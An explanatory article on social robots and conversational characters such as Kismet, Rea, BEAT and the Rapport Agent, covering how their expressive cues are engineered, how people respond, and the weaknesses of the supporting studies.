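# Social robots and virtual characters that imitate human expression: how they are built, how people respond, and where the approach fails

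## What these machines copy from people, and why designers copied it

A social robot is a physical robot designed to interact with people through social signals such as gaze, speech, gesture and facial expression. An embodied conversational agent is an animated character, on a screen or in virtual reality, that converses in speech or text while using its face, gaze and hands. Both have spread since the late 1990s as toys, museum guides, tutors and health coaches. Both rely on expressive cues, the visible or audible signals (a smile, a nod, a rising tone) that people read as signs of feeling, attention or intention.

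A robot's expressive cues can affect people strongly. In one session at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a volunteer scolded Kismet, an expressive robot head, and the head dipped. She kept scolding it in a lower and lower voice until the face frowned, then stopped. Breazeal (2003), who designed the robot, reported in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* that several volunteers in this small study turned to the experimenter with an anguished look after scolding it and said they felt "terrible" or "guilty".

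Programmers made the head lower so that people would react, but the guilt came from the volunteers. Anthropomorphism is an observer's attribution of human qualities to something that is not human, while anthropomorphic design gives a machine a human-like appearance, behaviour or way of speaking. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) makes the same distinction and notes that people anthropomorphise even machines with no deliberately human features, as when they name a robot vacuum cleaner.

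A robot can seem social with little design. Breazeal found this before Kismet, when she worked at MIT on a humanoid torso called Cog. The team ran two of Cog's programs together. One made the arm reach and grasp repeatedly, and the other turned the eyes and head towards anything that moved. The programs exchanged no data. When Breazeal wiggled an eraser on the table, the eyes followed it, and the arm reached and missed. In her doctoral thesis, *Sociable Machines* (2000), she recalled that to an onlooker Cog seemed to be playing a game of trying to pick up the eraser while she helped. She concluded that social interaction with robots was easier to achieve than she had thought.

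### Computers as social actors

The idea that most encouraged robot designers came from research on desktop computers. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford, ran a long series of experiments in which they took a finding about how people treat one another and replaced one of the people with a computer. In the best-known experiment, volunteers worked through a lesson on a computer and then rated how well it had taught them. Some gave their ratings on the same computer, others on a different computer or on paper. Those who used the same computer rated it more highly, much as people soften a judgement when the person they are judging asks for it.

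Other experiments in the series followed the same pattern. Volunteers felt good when a computer complimented them, and in team games they sided with a computer against a person from another team. According to Breazeal (2005), in *Designing Socially Intelligent Robots*, they strongly denied before the experiments that they could treat a computer like a person, and afterwards still insisted that they had treated it as a machine. The finding that people apply social rules to computers that show social cues, while knowing that they are machines, is called "computers as social actors". Very few cues are needed, and Breazeal pointed out that a text interface alone is enough.

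Reeves and Nass argued that the human brain evolved in a world where only humans showed rich social behaviour, so anything that behaves socially triggers the responses people have to each other, and suppressing those responses takes effort. The experiments provide much stronger evidence that people respond this way than that evolution is the reason, because a habit of politeness learned in childhood could produce the same ratings.

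A person can be polite to a computer and still sincerely say that it is only a machine, so the finding does not show that people are fooled. Takayama (2011), in *Perspectives on agency*, traces much of the confusion on this point to a failure to separate how a machine seems during an interaction from what a person believes about it on reflection. The psychologist Herbert Clark and a collaborator have since made a similar point about robots, in work that Stanford News described in *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots*. On this view, people treat a social robot as both a character and a machine, and switch between the two without much trouble. For example, a person pats a small dinosaur robot, which closes its eyes in apparent contentment. When the robot freezes, the same person flips it over to check the batteries.

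### What designers took from infants

Robot designers borrowed just as heavily from research on babies. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz introduced the term "baby schema" for infant-like features, such as large eyes and a round face, that tend to prompt caring behaviour in adults. Kismet has the large eyes, and Breazeal's thesis includes a diagram of the schema in its chapter on the robot's body. An infant-like look also keeps expectations low. Breazeal wanted people to treat Kismet as a young creature and so expect no more than its sensors, motors and software could deliver. Other teams have achieved the same effect with a story. Robohub's *Understanding social robotics* describes Robin, a small humanoid robot that teaches children with diabetes to manage their illness. The children hear that Robin is a toddler, and they use this to explain the faults in its speech.

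More fundamentally, designers copied how adults respond to a baby's signals. Developmental psychologists whom Breazeal drew on argue that carers treat an infant's early movements as meaningful long before the infant means anything by them. By about six weeks a baby coos, frowns, waves and kicks, and the carer reads all this as feelings, wishes and replies. She pauses as she talks and treats whatever the baby does in the pauses as its turn in the conversation. At around four months the baby begins to break off eye contact and look elsewhere, apparently at nothing, and the carer assumes that some object has caught its interest. If the baby's arm then moves towards a toy, she hands the toy over, which turns an arbitrary movement into an act directed at an object. Her responses are contingent, meaning that their timing and form depend on what the baby has just done. Because they are also consistent,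 the baby gradually learns what its movements mean to other people.

Kismet's designers bet that adults would interpret a robot's movements as intentional. In *How to build robots that make friends and influence people*, Breazeal and Scassellati wrote that Kismet "exploits natural human social tendencies to convey intentionality", meaning the impression that it has beliefs, desires and intentions. They therefore gave the robot movements that a carer could interpret, and left much of the interpretation to the carer.

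Adults help a baby by reading meaning into its behaviour because the baby eventually comes to share those meanings. Kismet did not, so the analogy is incomplete. In her thesis, Breazeal built the social behaviour that might one day support such learning, but left the learning itself to future work.

### When people anthropomorphise

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three factors govern how readily people anthropomorphise. These could help explain why one person talks to a vacuum cleaner and another does not, which neither Reeves and Nass's results nor the research on infants explains. The first factor is elicited agent knowledge. People know far more about humans than about any other kind of agent, so they explain a strange machine in human terms until they understand well enough how it works. The second is effectance motivation, the wish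 to understand and predict one's surroundings, which is stronger when somebody has a pressing reason to explain a machine's behaviour. The third is sociality motivation, the desire for social contact, which people who lack company often satisfy by treating non-human things as human.

If this account is right, it affects how to interpret studies of social robots, because volunteers who meet a robot for the first time should anthropomorphise it more than they would after living with it for a year. Companion machines are often intended for isolated people, who should be among the quickest to see a person in one. Babel and colleagues note that later research has complicated the picture, giving a larger role to the individual's history and traits, how the machine is introduced, and the machine's features.

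### Four classes of social robot

Social robots vary greatly in how much lies behind their expressive surface. In *Toward sociable robots*, Breazeal (2003) proposed four classes, based on how well a robot can support the social model that people apply to it and how complex an interaction it can handle. The definitions below follow *A Survey of Socially Interactive Robots* (Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn, 2002).

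- Socially evocative robots rely on the human tendency to anthropomorphise and on the feelings that come with nurturing something. Furby, a hamster-like toy whose behaviour changes the more a child plays with it, fits here.
- Social interface robots use human-like cues to make a machine easier to deal with, and have only a shallow model of social behaviour behind the cues. A museum tour guide robot with an expressive face is a typical case.
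- Socially receptive robots are socially passive but can benefit from contact with people, for example by learning through imitation. Humanoid robots that learn to reproduce a person's gestures belong in this class.
- Sociable robots start interactions themselves, in order to satisfy internal aims that their designers have programmed. Kismet, which has a "drive" to engage people, is Breazeal's own example.

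These classes describe the machinery, which a user cannot see. A child may well attribute as much to a Furby as a visitor to MIT did to Kismet. Fong and colleagues make a related distinction between biologically inspired and functional design. Designers who take the first approach, as Breazeal did, try to reproduce inside the machine some of the processes that psychologists and ethologists find in living creatures. Functional designers want only the outward impression, so they need to know only which signs lead people to see beliefs and desires in something. Recorded speech may be enough for a short encounter. The makers of Sparky, a remote-controlled robot, took their methods from cartoon animators, who had long known how to suggest emotion through motion.

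### The case for imitation

Designers gave two main reasons for copying people: users would need no training, and they would willingly teach the machine and help it.

Designers copied human expression partly so that people could use robots without training. Robots were about to leave the factory and meet people of every age and level of education, all of them already experts in social interaction. To use a device well, a person needs a workable idea of what it will do next and why, and a face that shows interest or distress provides one at a glance. Designers could also rely on people's habit of treating things as human. Breazeal (1999) observed that people "shamelessly anthropomorphize their pets, computers, toys", and that this makes the thing seem more familiar and the interaction more comfortable.

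It was unclear how well the evidence of the time applied to robots. *Designing Sociable Robots* cites more than 70 studies from a ten-year period in which people applied social rules to interactive software, but the software ran on desktop computers. In her thesis, Breazeal makes the advantages conditional on Reeves and Nass's findings holding for humanoid robots. She later cautioned, in *Social Interactions in HRI*, that autonomous robots are a very different technology from desktop computers.

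In Breazeal's analysis, a robot that learns in a home or an office faces three problems. It has to find out which of the many things it senses matter for the task, which of its many possible actions to try, and whether the attempt succeeded. A human teacher can help with all three through ordinary social behavior. The teacher can look at an object or shake it to show that it matters. Demonstrating the task narrows down the actions worth trying, which is easier if robot and teacher have similar bodies. The teacher can also smile, frown or change tone to let the robot know how it did. The robot's own expressions guide the teacher in turn, who can slow down when the robot looks confused. This depends on the teacher wanting the robot to succeed, which is partly why designers give it an appealing face.

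Neither reason obviously calls for a physical body. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) points out that most of these robots do their jobs without lifting or moving anything. A virtual character is also simpler and cheaper. Builders of embodied conversational agents applied much the same reasoning to characters on screen. Rea, a synthetic estate agent from the MIT Media Lab, answered questions about property with speech, gaze and gesture, and Steve, from the University of Southern California, taught people to operate equipment on a virtual ship.

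Designers soon began using imitation to change what people do as well. In 2002, Fong and colleagues listed "persuasive machine" among the applications of social robots. Bickmore and Picard, in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, proposed relational agents, which build and maintain a social and emotional relationship with the user over many sessions, and tested one as an exercise coach. This use of imitation is riskier because the cues that make a machine easy to use can also make people less able to refuse it. Critics such as Babel and colleagues consider some of these designs deceptive.

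### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these effects in several ways, and the results are hard to compare, partly because the criteria for success differ from one robot to the next, as Fong and colleagues observed. A working prototype shows that engineers can produce a given expression and that at least some people recognise it. A laboratory experiment that varies only one cue can show that the cue changes what people say or do during a short encounter. A trial lasting weeks or months can show whether that change outlasts the novelty effect, the strong early response that fades with familiarity, and whether users end up better off. Bickmore and Picard give the example of Clippit, the animated assistant in Microsoft Office, which they assume did well in short tests but which many users came to loathe. Field observation and case reports can show that a reaction, such as grief over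 a broken robot, occurs in ordinary life, but seldom how common it is. Ethical argument can establish what designers owe users, given a set of facts about how those users respond.

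## Kismet: a robot head that used emotion to manage its carers

Kismet is a head without a body and can do little for itself. Its eyes lose track of a toy that moves too fast, and when a person leans in too close, the cameras behind its pupils capture only part of her face. She could quickly fix either problem if she knew about it, so Breazeal and her colleagues, who began work on the robot in 1997, used its expressions to alert her. A frightened or annoyed look means the robot is getting more stimulation than it can process, and a bored or sad look means it is getting too little.

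The team called this principle social amplification. Kismet draws back when something comes too close, which gives its cameras only a little more room. But people take the movement as a cue to back away, and Breazeal explained in MIT News' *Team builds 'sociable' robot* that their response can have a larger effect than the movement itself.

In descriptions of Kismet, words like "fear" and "boredom" name parts of a control program. Breazeal wrote in her thesis that "Kismet is not conscious, so it does not have feelings."

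### Hardware and drives

The head is about one and a half times the size of an adult's. It has 21 degrees of freedom, or independent movements: three direct the gaze, three move the neck, and 15 move the eyelids, eyebrows, ears, lips and jaw. It has four colour cameras. The two behind the pupils have a narrow field of view for detail, and the two between the eyes have a wide one. Anyone who talks to the robot wears a small microphone.

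At the base of the software are three "drives", which Breazeal modelled on hunger and tiredness in animals. The social drive calls for contact with people, the stimulation drive for toys and other things to look at, and the fatigue drive for rest. Each drive is a number that climbs steadily unless the robot gets what the drive calls for. Its range has three regimes:

- Under-stimulated: nobody is there, or nothing much is happening. The robot looks bored and, in time, sad.
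- Balanced: the right kind of thing is present at the right intensity. The robot looks content or interested.
- Overwhelmed: the person or toy is too close, too fast or too insistent. The robot looks distressed.

To keep the stimulation drive in balance, somebody has to move a toy at a suitable speed and distance. The fatigue drive rises for as long as Kismet is awake, and above a threshold the robot "sleeps", which returns all three drives to balance. If someone keeps playing with it, the robot cannot sleep, and the blocked goal eventually produces an angry face. The designers expected people to interpret this as the crankiness of a tired child.

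The perception system that fed the robot's drives was crude. In *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker*, Breazeal and Scassellati described a trial in which the face-finding program classified a plush toy cow as a person. The cow satisfied the social drive and the robot looked happy. When the experimenter turned the cow so that only its back showed, the drive drifted towards "lonely" again.

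### From an event to an emotion

Kismet's drives change slowly and give it something like a mood. Events trigger its emotions, which last only seconds. The nine emotions are anger, disgust, fear, joy, sorrow and surprise, along with interest, boredom and calm.

Information from the cameras and microphone goes first to small programs called releasers, a term from ethology for the few features that trigger a particular animal behaviour. A releaser becomes active when a particular combination of outside events and internal conditions holds. A colourful toy that moves gently at a comfortable distance activates the "desired toy" releaser if the robot is serving its stimulation drive, and the "undesired toy" releaser if it is serving its social drive. The same toy activates the "threatening toy" releaser if it comes too close and too fast. Internal conditions also determine whether an empty view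 counts as a loss, as when Kismet is searching for company, or as a success, as when it is escaping.

Next, the program attaches three tags to each active releaser, each with a value between −1250 and +1250. Arousal is how stimulating the event is, valence is how good or bad it is for the robot, and stance is whether the robot should approach or withdraw. Breazeal took the idea from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who had proposed that the brain marks incoming information with emotional significance. Her team set the values by hand. Praise has positive valence and fairly high arousal, while scolding has negative valence and low arousal. When the robot keeps failing to reach a goal, valence is negative and stance shifts gradually from withdrawal towards approach, so frustration turns into anger. Because the program uses the same three tags for sights, sounds, drives and goals, it can combine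 them.

Each emotion has a filter that admits only the tags that suit it. For example, the filters for sorrow, fear, anger and disgust all admit a strongly negative valence. The program averages the tags each filter admits, and the emotion scores higher the deeper the result lies within its region of the three scales. If any of the three tags is missing, the score is zero. An earlier version averaged all the tags at once. When the robot was tired (low arousal) and a threatening toy appeared (high arousal, very negative valence), the two cancelled out, leaving only mild displeasure, which was not enough to make the robot protect itself.

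The emotions then compete, each with an activation level that the program computes as follows:

*activation = score from the filter + bias + persistence − decay*

The bias makes some emotions easier to trigger than others. Persistence keeps the robot from flickering between two emotions, and decay returns an active emotion to its resting level within seconds. Only the emotion with the highest activation takes effect. That emotion has to pass one threshold to change the robot's face and a higher one to change its behavior, so the person sees the fear before the robot tries to escape and has a chance to stop what they are doing.

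### Nine postures, one face

Kismet mixes its facial expressions from nine "basis postures" instead of storing one face for each emotion. Each posture sets most or all of the facial motors. The winning emotion's arousal, valence and stance give a position on three scales, which together form an affect space, and the program mixes a face to match that position. Six of the postures mark the ends of the scales: high arousal (which looks like surprise), low arousal (tiredness), positive valence (contentment), negative valence (unhappiness), open stance (acceptance) and closed stance (sternness). The other three supply details that these cannot produce, which are the snarl of anger, the grimace of fear and the lopsided lip of disgust.

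With P standing for a posture, Breazeal's formula is:

- face = arousal part + valence part + stance part
- arousal part = α × P(high) + (1 − α) × P(low)
- valence part = β × P(positive) + (1 − β) × P(negative)
- stance part = F + (1 − δ) × [γ × P(open) + (1 − γ) × P(closed)]
- F = f(anger) × P(anger) + f(fear) × P(fear) + f(disgust) × P(disgust)
- δ = f(anger) + f(fear) + f(disgust)

The weights α, β and γ run from 0 to 1 and depend on the robot's position on the arousal, valence and stance scales. Each of the three special postures has a weight f, which equals 1 when the robot's state matches that posture's position in the affect space and falls linearly to 0 as the state moves away. It falls over a short distance, so the three special postures do not overlap. As one of them takes effect, δ rises and the ordinary mix of open and closed stance fades out.

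This method gives a continuous range of facial expressions. For instance, positive valence with a closed stance produces a sly grin. The face also moves gradually from one state to the next, so a person soothing the robot can see whether they are succeeding.

### A toy waved too close

If somebody shakes a colourful toy right in front of Kismet's eyes, the cameras supply its colour, size, motion and distance. Together these activate the "threatening toy" releaser, which is tagged +1200 for arousal, −1000 for valence and −1000 for stance.

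Of the nine emotions, only fear matches all three tags. Anger matches on arousal and valence but not on stance, because anger goes with approach. Disgust and sorrow match on valence and stance but not on arousal. Fear therefore wins, and if nothing else contributes, its position in the affect space is (1200, −1000, −1000).

To get from there to a face one has to turn positions into weights, and the formula leaves open how to do so. The simplest assumption is a straight line, weight = (value + 1250) / 2500. This gives α = 2450/2500 = 0.98, and β = γ = 250/2500 = 0.10. Assume also that the state is close enough to the fear posture for f(fear) to be 0.8, with the weights for anger and disgust at zero. Then:

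- arousal part = 0.98 × P(high) + 0.02 × P(low)
- valence part = 0.10 × P(positive) + 0.90 × P(negative)
- stance part = 0.80 × P(fear) + 0.02 × P(open) + 0.18 × P(closed)

High arousal widens the eyes and lifts the ears, negative valence knits the brows and turns the lips down, and the fear posture adds a grimace. The weights add up to three instead of one, so the postures make most sense as displacements from a neutral face. If the toy keeps coming, fear passes its second threshold, and Kismet shuts its eyes and turns its head away.

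According to Breazeal's 2003 paper, people who see this "typically realize that the robot is reacting adversely" and back off. The evidence that they back off is thin. The paper refers to the earlier trials with Scassellati, in which the person who backed off was the experimenter. In one trial, the experimenter waved a hand gently until the stimulation drive was in balance and the robot looked interested. From about 45 seconds, the experimenter made large sweeping movements, and at about 75 seconds the fear level reached 1500 on a scale that went up to 2000. The experimenter stopped, and the fear subsided. (Breazeal's thesis gives the same timings and levels for a waving toy.) In another trial, which Breazeal and Scassellati plotted over 50 seconds, the toy kept moving until Kismet turned away. Kismet looked displeased and then fearful, and at 44 seconds it turned its neck far enough to lose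 sight of the toy.

These runs show that the mechanism works as designed, but the experimenter knew what the expressions were for. Breazeal acknowledged in her thesis that she had not yet seen how newcomers would interpret the fear and escape responses, since visitors rarely do anything threatening to a robot.

She did have evidence for a milder version. Four people aged 12 to 28 who had never met Kismet each spent 20 to 30 minutes with it. When they brought their faces very close, the robot shrank back, sometimes with an annoyed look. One man immediately asked whether he was too close and offered to move. Another visitor, who had leaned in to see what would happen, pushed the chair back about three feet and apologised. Kismet also cranes its neck and waggles its ears to call people closer. The youngest visitor understood this as an invitation to play, but a few people in earlier sessions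 had not recognised it as a call.

### Could people read the face?

Kismet's expressions can manage its carers only if people recognise them. Breazeal tested this with two questionnaires. In one, 17 people looked at colour photographs of Kismet and chose the best of ten labels for each. Twelve were children aged about 12, and the other five were adults who had not seen the robot before. In the other, six 12-year-olds and one woman watched video clips that showed body posture as well as the face, and chose from seven labels.

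| Expression | Correct, photographs (17 people, chance 10%) | Correct, video (7 people, chance 14%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorrow | 83% | 86% |
| Joy | 82% | 57% |
| Surprise | 82% | 71% |
| Anger | 77% | 86% |
| Disgust | 71% | 86% |
| Stern | 54% | not shown |
| Fear | 47% | 86% |
| Interest | not shown | 71% |

People clearly did better than guessing, but the percentages look more precise than they are. The video test had seven people, so each answer changes a result by 14 percentage points. Four of the seven identified joy correctly, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The figures for the stern face fit 13 answers, not 17, so some people seem to have skipped it.

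Fear, which the toy example depends on, was the hardest expression to recognise in photographs. Eight of the 17 people identified it correctly and three chose surprise, which is close, but five chose joy, interest or acceptance. Breazeal blamed the lips, which curl up slightly at the ends where they join the motors.

She also suggested that movement makes the expressions easier to recognise, since the average rose from 71% for photographs to 78% for video. But the video viewers were different people and had fewer labels to choose from, so movement may not explain all of the rise.

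A third test used no emotion words. Ten people, half of them children, saw photographs of nine Kismet faces and matched each to one of 12 line drawings of human faces. Guessing would be right about 8% of the time. Breazeal found at least 70% agreement for the six basic emotions, and all ten people matched the angry face correctly. This is good evidence that the robot's brows and lips resemble human ones in the intended way. It is weaker evidence that people would see an emotion in them without a drawing to compare. Breazeal wrote that stronger claims would need more extensive studies.

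### Praise, scolding and taking turns

Kismet also responded to tone of voice. Its program used pitch and loudness, not words, to sort speech into praise, prohibition, bids for attention, comfort and neutral speech. It relied on research by the psychologist Anne Fernald, who found that mothers use distinct melodies for the first four when they talk to babies. Praise, for instance, has an exaggerated rise and fall, while prohibitions are low and clipped. Breazeal (2002) reported in *Regulation and Entrainment in Human–Robot Interaction* that the program classified 82% of 371 test utterances correctly.

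Those utterances came from women who regularly looked after the robot. To test the program on other speakers, the team asked five women aged 23 to 54, including one regular carer, to praise, scold and soothe Kismet, to try to get its attention, and to signal when they thought it had understood. They spoke English, Russian, French, German and Indonesian. Among the newcomers' most forceful utterances, the program recognised 87% of the scoldings but only 40% of the bids for attention. It recognised one of their 14 weakest attempts at praise.

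The women still managed, because they could see the robot's mistakes in its expression. One told Kismet that it was a pretty robot, and it lowered its head and looked sad. She said "Oh no", sat back, and tried again in a high, excited voice, and the robot lifted its head and smiled. All of the women repeated themselves with variations until the face changed as they wanted, and some adjusted their voices to get a bigger smile or a deeper droop. As the designers had hoped, the expressions made it possible for people to work with a fairly unreliable speech program. The robot took about a second and a half to react, but nobody seemed to mind, partly because people tend to say such things several times.

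Several of the women reported feeling guilty about scolding the robot. Breazeal also observed what she called affective mirroring. When the robot dipped its head, the woman would lower her own and scold it again, and the robot would sink further, until both had the same dejected posture. They also matched each other during praise, with heads up and bodies leaning forward.

The cause of the guilt is unclear. Breazeal's interpretation, that the robot's saddened face and posture aroused empathy, fits the timing, because the women reacted just after the head drooped. But they had been told to scold the robot until they felt that it had got the message, which gave them a reason to continue until it looked miserable. They were also being watched by an experimenter, and scolding anything on instruction in front of a stranger might make a person uncomfortable. The study did not include the comparisons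 needed to test Breazeal's interpretation, such as the same task with the face switched off, or with the sad face appearing at random moments instead of in response to the scolding.

A few clear cases are enough to establish that a machine with 15 facial motors can make an adult feel guilty, which nobody could have been sure of beforehand. But five women are too few to show how common the reaction is, and the tests don't show whether it would recur on a second visit. They also don't show that Kismet needed its elaborate emotion system. Half a dozen fixed faces, triggered by a simple list of rules, might have produced the same guilt.

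Similar doubts apply to the study of turn-taking, in which four people new to Kismet talked with it while it babbled back. The robot raised its brows or leaned forward to offer a turn and looked away to keep one. It needed a pause of at least half a second before it could reply, about twice as long as people need, and at first it often interrupted. Breazeal counted 82.5% of turns as clean on average, and the smooth stretches tended to grow longer. In one person's session they lasted 7, 21 and then 44 seconds. She concluded that people were adapting to the robot's cues. They did use shorter phrases and wait longer, but they may have been adapting to the delay alone, as people do on a bad telephone line with no face to guide them. A session with the brows and gaze held still would have shown how much the cues contributed.

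### Do faces show emotions?

Kismet's design combines two long-opposed schools of psychology. Its list of emotions comes largely from basic-emotion theory, whose best-known advocate, Paul Ekman, held that evolution gave humans a small set of emotions, each with a facial expression that people everywhere recognise. Its method of mixing expressions owes more to dimensional accounts, especially that of James Russell, who placed expressions on two scales, pleasure and arousal, and asked what an observer can read from a face. Breazeal added a third scale, stance, mainly to keep the robot from confusing anger and fear, which lie close together on Russell's map although an angry animal attacks and a frightened one flees.

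*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, examined the evidence that faces reveal emotions. It found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that the link is weak. Angry people often don't scowl, and people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. How people express a given emotion also varies with culture and situation, and between individuals in the same situation.

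Barrett and her colleagues also criticized the usual tests, in which people look at a posed face and pick an emotion from a short list. The list tells people which answers to consider and lets them find the expected one by elimination. Agreement drops when people have to come up with their own word, and drops further in some small, remote societies. Breazeal's questionnaires also used fixed lists, because she had few participants and people describe expressions in many different ways, but that variety is what the critics want to measure. Elimination was especially easy in the video test, which had seven clips and seven labels, one for each.

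Researchers in the basic-emotion tradition replied in the same journal. In *Mapping the Passions* (2019), Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner argued that testing six stereotyped faces does not show whether expressions carry information. In their view, people distinguish dozens of emotions using face, body and voice together, and neither the basic six nor valence and arousal capture more than a fraction of the differences. Two years later, Cowen, Keltner and others used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. However, the network had learned its labels from English-speaking raters in India, so the study is better evidence of what faces look like in certain situations than of what the people in the videos felt.

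The reply does little to support the theory behind Kismet, since it rejects both of the models that the robot combines as too simple. But Kismet can work even if neither model is true of people. Barrett and her colleagues doubt that human faces are reliable and specific signs of emotion. Kismet's faces are, because its programmers made them that way. Whenever the fear process wins, for example, it produces the fear face. The robot only needs observers to agree roughly on what response that face calls for. Cartoon characters rely on the same kind of agreement, whether or not real people look like that when they are frightened.

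A rough reading of Kismet's expression is often enough for a person to respond appropriately. Someone who mistakes its fear for anger or disgust will probably still put the toy down. The harmful mistake is to take an unpleasant state for a pleasant one, as did the five people who saw joy, interest or acceptance in the frightened face. For guiding carers, the share of people who can tell pleasant expressions from unpleasant ones therefore matters more than the share who pick the right word.

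Barrett's emphasis on context partly favours the robot. Someone who has just shaken a toy in its face has far more information than someone looking at a photograph, so the 47% for fear may understate how well people would recognise it in practice. But people may rely mostly on the context, and any sudden change of expression might make them stop. Researchers could test this by having the robot show surprise or a smile where the program calls for fear, and seeing whether people still back off.

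The criticism is more damaging to machines that try to infer a user's feelings from the user's face, because they depend on the link that Barrett and her colleagues found to be weak. Kismet looked for faces and eyes but did not interpret expressions, and Breazeal listed reasoning about other people's emotions among the next steps.

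## How conversational characters are built, from scripted agents to language models

Kismet answered people in babble, so its expressions never had to match its words. A character that speaks in sentences has to look away, raise its eyebrows and move its hands at the right moments. Untrained animators often get this wrong, for example by making a character point at the listener on the word "you". Cassell, Vilhjálmsson and Bickmore observed in *BEAT* that people do this only when they are contrasting "you" with somebody else.

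### Rea and BEAT: gestures that follow the sentence

Justine Cassell's group at the MIT Media Lab had already worked on the problem with Rea, the synthetic estate agent. Rea appeared on a large projection screen, while two cameras tracked the visitor's head and hands and a microphone picked up speech. *Embodiment in Conversational Interfaces* (Cassell, Bickmore and colleagues, 1999) separated a behaviour's function in a conversation from the behaviour itself. A nod, an "mm-hmm" and an "I see" all show a speaker that the listener is following, so Rea's program first selected the function, giving feedback, and then selected one of these behaviours.

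The program interpreted the visitor's behaviour in the same way, taking into account who was speaking at the time:

| What the visitor does | What the program infers | What Rea does |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures while Rea is talking | Wants a turn | Stops at the end of the sentence |
| Speaks while Rea is talking | Is taking the turn | Stops at once |
| Pauses for less than half a second | Wants feedback | Nods or says "mm-hmm" |
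| Finishes a statement and keeps gesturing | Is keeping the turn | Waits |
| Finishes a statement and stops moving, or asks a question | Is giving up the turn | Replies |

Rea's replies were much cruder than its timing. Rea mostly mirrored features of the visitor's last sentence, as Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot Eliza had done in the 1960s. The team later added a planner for small talk, which Bickmore outlined in *Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*. The planner balanced business goals, such as finding out a buyer's price range, against the risk of getting too personal too soon, and could have Rea tell a story before asking about money. Bickmore and Cassell reported that such social dialogue can significantly affect how much users trust a character.

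In 1999 the team had not yet tested Rea on users. The best evidence for its approach came from Gandalf, an earlier character that talked about the solar system. Users preferred Gandalf, which could manage turn-taking, to a character that could only express emotions, although they spoke less fluently with Gandalf.

Other designers of the time avoided human figures and used a parrot or marbles with eyes, because they thought a human body would lead users to expect more than the software could deliver. Breazeal gave Kismet an infant's looks for a similar reason. Cassell and colleagues disagreed, arguing that a humanoid is easier to deal with than a marble because people already know how to talk to a person. Their argument is more convincing for turn-taking, which Rea could handle to some extent, than for the content of Rea's replies.

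BEAT, a toolkit that the group built after Rea, takes typed text and works out the gestures, gaze and intonation to go with it. It divides each clause into a theme, which links back to what has already come up, and a rheme, which adds something new. People gesture mostly during the rheme, and BEAT's rules follow suit:

- Gaze: the character looks away at the start of an utterance and during 70% of other themes. It looks at the listener at the end of an utterance and during 73% of other rhemes.
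- Eyebrows: they go up when the rheme describes an object.
- Voice: new words get a pitch accent, whose shape differs between theme and rheme.
- Hands: the default is a "beat", a formless flick of the hand. If BEAT's database lists something as unusual, the character makes a gesture that depicts the unusual feature.

In the sentence "It is some kind of a virtual actor", the theme is "it is", so the character starts by looking away. After about half a second it reaches "some", looks at the listener and raises its eyebrows. It then makes a beat gesture on "kind". The database lists professionals as normally real people, so "virtual" is surprising, and at 1.3 seconds the character uses both hands to make the gesture the animator supplied for that word. When the next sentence mentions "the actor" again, the hands stay still because the actor has already been introduced.

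These rules depend on how new and unusual the information is, so unless an animator intervenes, a character will raise its eyebrows in the same places whether it is announcing a death or a birth.

### The Rapport Agent: listening without understanding

In 2006 Gratch, Okhmatovskaia and colleagues, in *Virtual Rapport*, presented a character that only listens. Their Rapport Agent, built at the University of Southern California (USC), ignores the meaning of what people tell it. It measures the pitch and loudness of the voice and follows the speaker's head with a stereo camera. An earlier version used these rules:

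- If the speaker's pitch drops or the voice gets louder, the character nods.
- If the speaker stumbles over words, the character shifts its posture or gaze.
- If the speaker shifts posture, looks away, nods or shakes their head, the character copies the movement.

Applying the rules mechanically produced so much repetition that people felt they were talking to a robot. The Rapport Agent's responses therefore depend on context and are partly random. For example, if the agent is looking straight ahead at a moment that calls for feedback, the designers can have it nod with a probability of 0.6 or glance up with a probability of 0.2.

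To test it, the team asked 28 employees of their own institute to watch a cartoon and retell it to the character, which supposedly reproduced the movements of another person. The Rapport Agent controlled the character for 16 of them and a random script for the other 12. People talked to the responsive character for a median of 189 seconds, compared with 99 for the random one, and they stumbled less often (0.13 times a second compared with 0.21). Two people in the random group said they had kept their stories short because the listener seemed uninterested. But the random script also left out nods, so the longer stories could be due to the timing of the character's movements or simply to the nodding.

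*Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents* (Gratch, Wang and colleagues, 2007) separated the effect of nodding from the effect of nodding in response to the speaker. One group of 24 people talked to the Rapport Agent. Another 24 saw a recording of its movements from an earlier session, so the kind and amount of nodding were the same but unrelated to what they were saying. The speakers retold clips from a training video about sexual harassment. The researchers compared the full groups and also 12 pairs, in which one person had prompted the nods live and the other had seen them replayed.

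| Measure | Live, all 24 | Replayed, all 24 | Live, 12 pairs | Replayed, 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport rating (0 to 8) | 5.0 | 4.8 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Words spoken | 345 | 403 | 299 | 459 |
| Fillers such as "um", per minute | 5.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Stumbles and fillers in total | 17.0 | 19.6 | 11.8 | 22.2 |

Gratch and colleagues concluded from the pairs that contingency matters, but the evidence for this is weak. None of the differences between the full groups was statistically significant. The researchers had picked the 12 pairs at random because several people had seen the same recording, so a different draw might have given a different result. They also tested many measures, some of which would differ by chance. And people said fewer words to the responsive character, whereas in 2006 they told it longer stories. The change of subject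 may explain some of this reversal, since people probably choose their words more carefully when they describe harassment.

In the same study, twenty speakers talked face to face with a human listener and rated rapport at 5.5 on average. The agent's 5.0 was not significantly lower, and the paper describes it as being as good as a human listener, but groups this small could easily miss a real difference. Speakers did find the agent significantly less trustworthy. A character that copied a real listener's head movements scored only 4.5, perhaps because it did not reproduce facial expressions, which are largely how human listeners respond.

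*Virtual Rapport 2.0* describes a successor that predicted more precisely when to give feedback and produced much stronger feelings of rapport. Its movements were also more natural, so better timing may account for only part of the gain.

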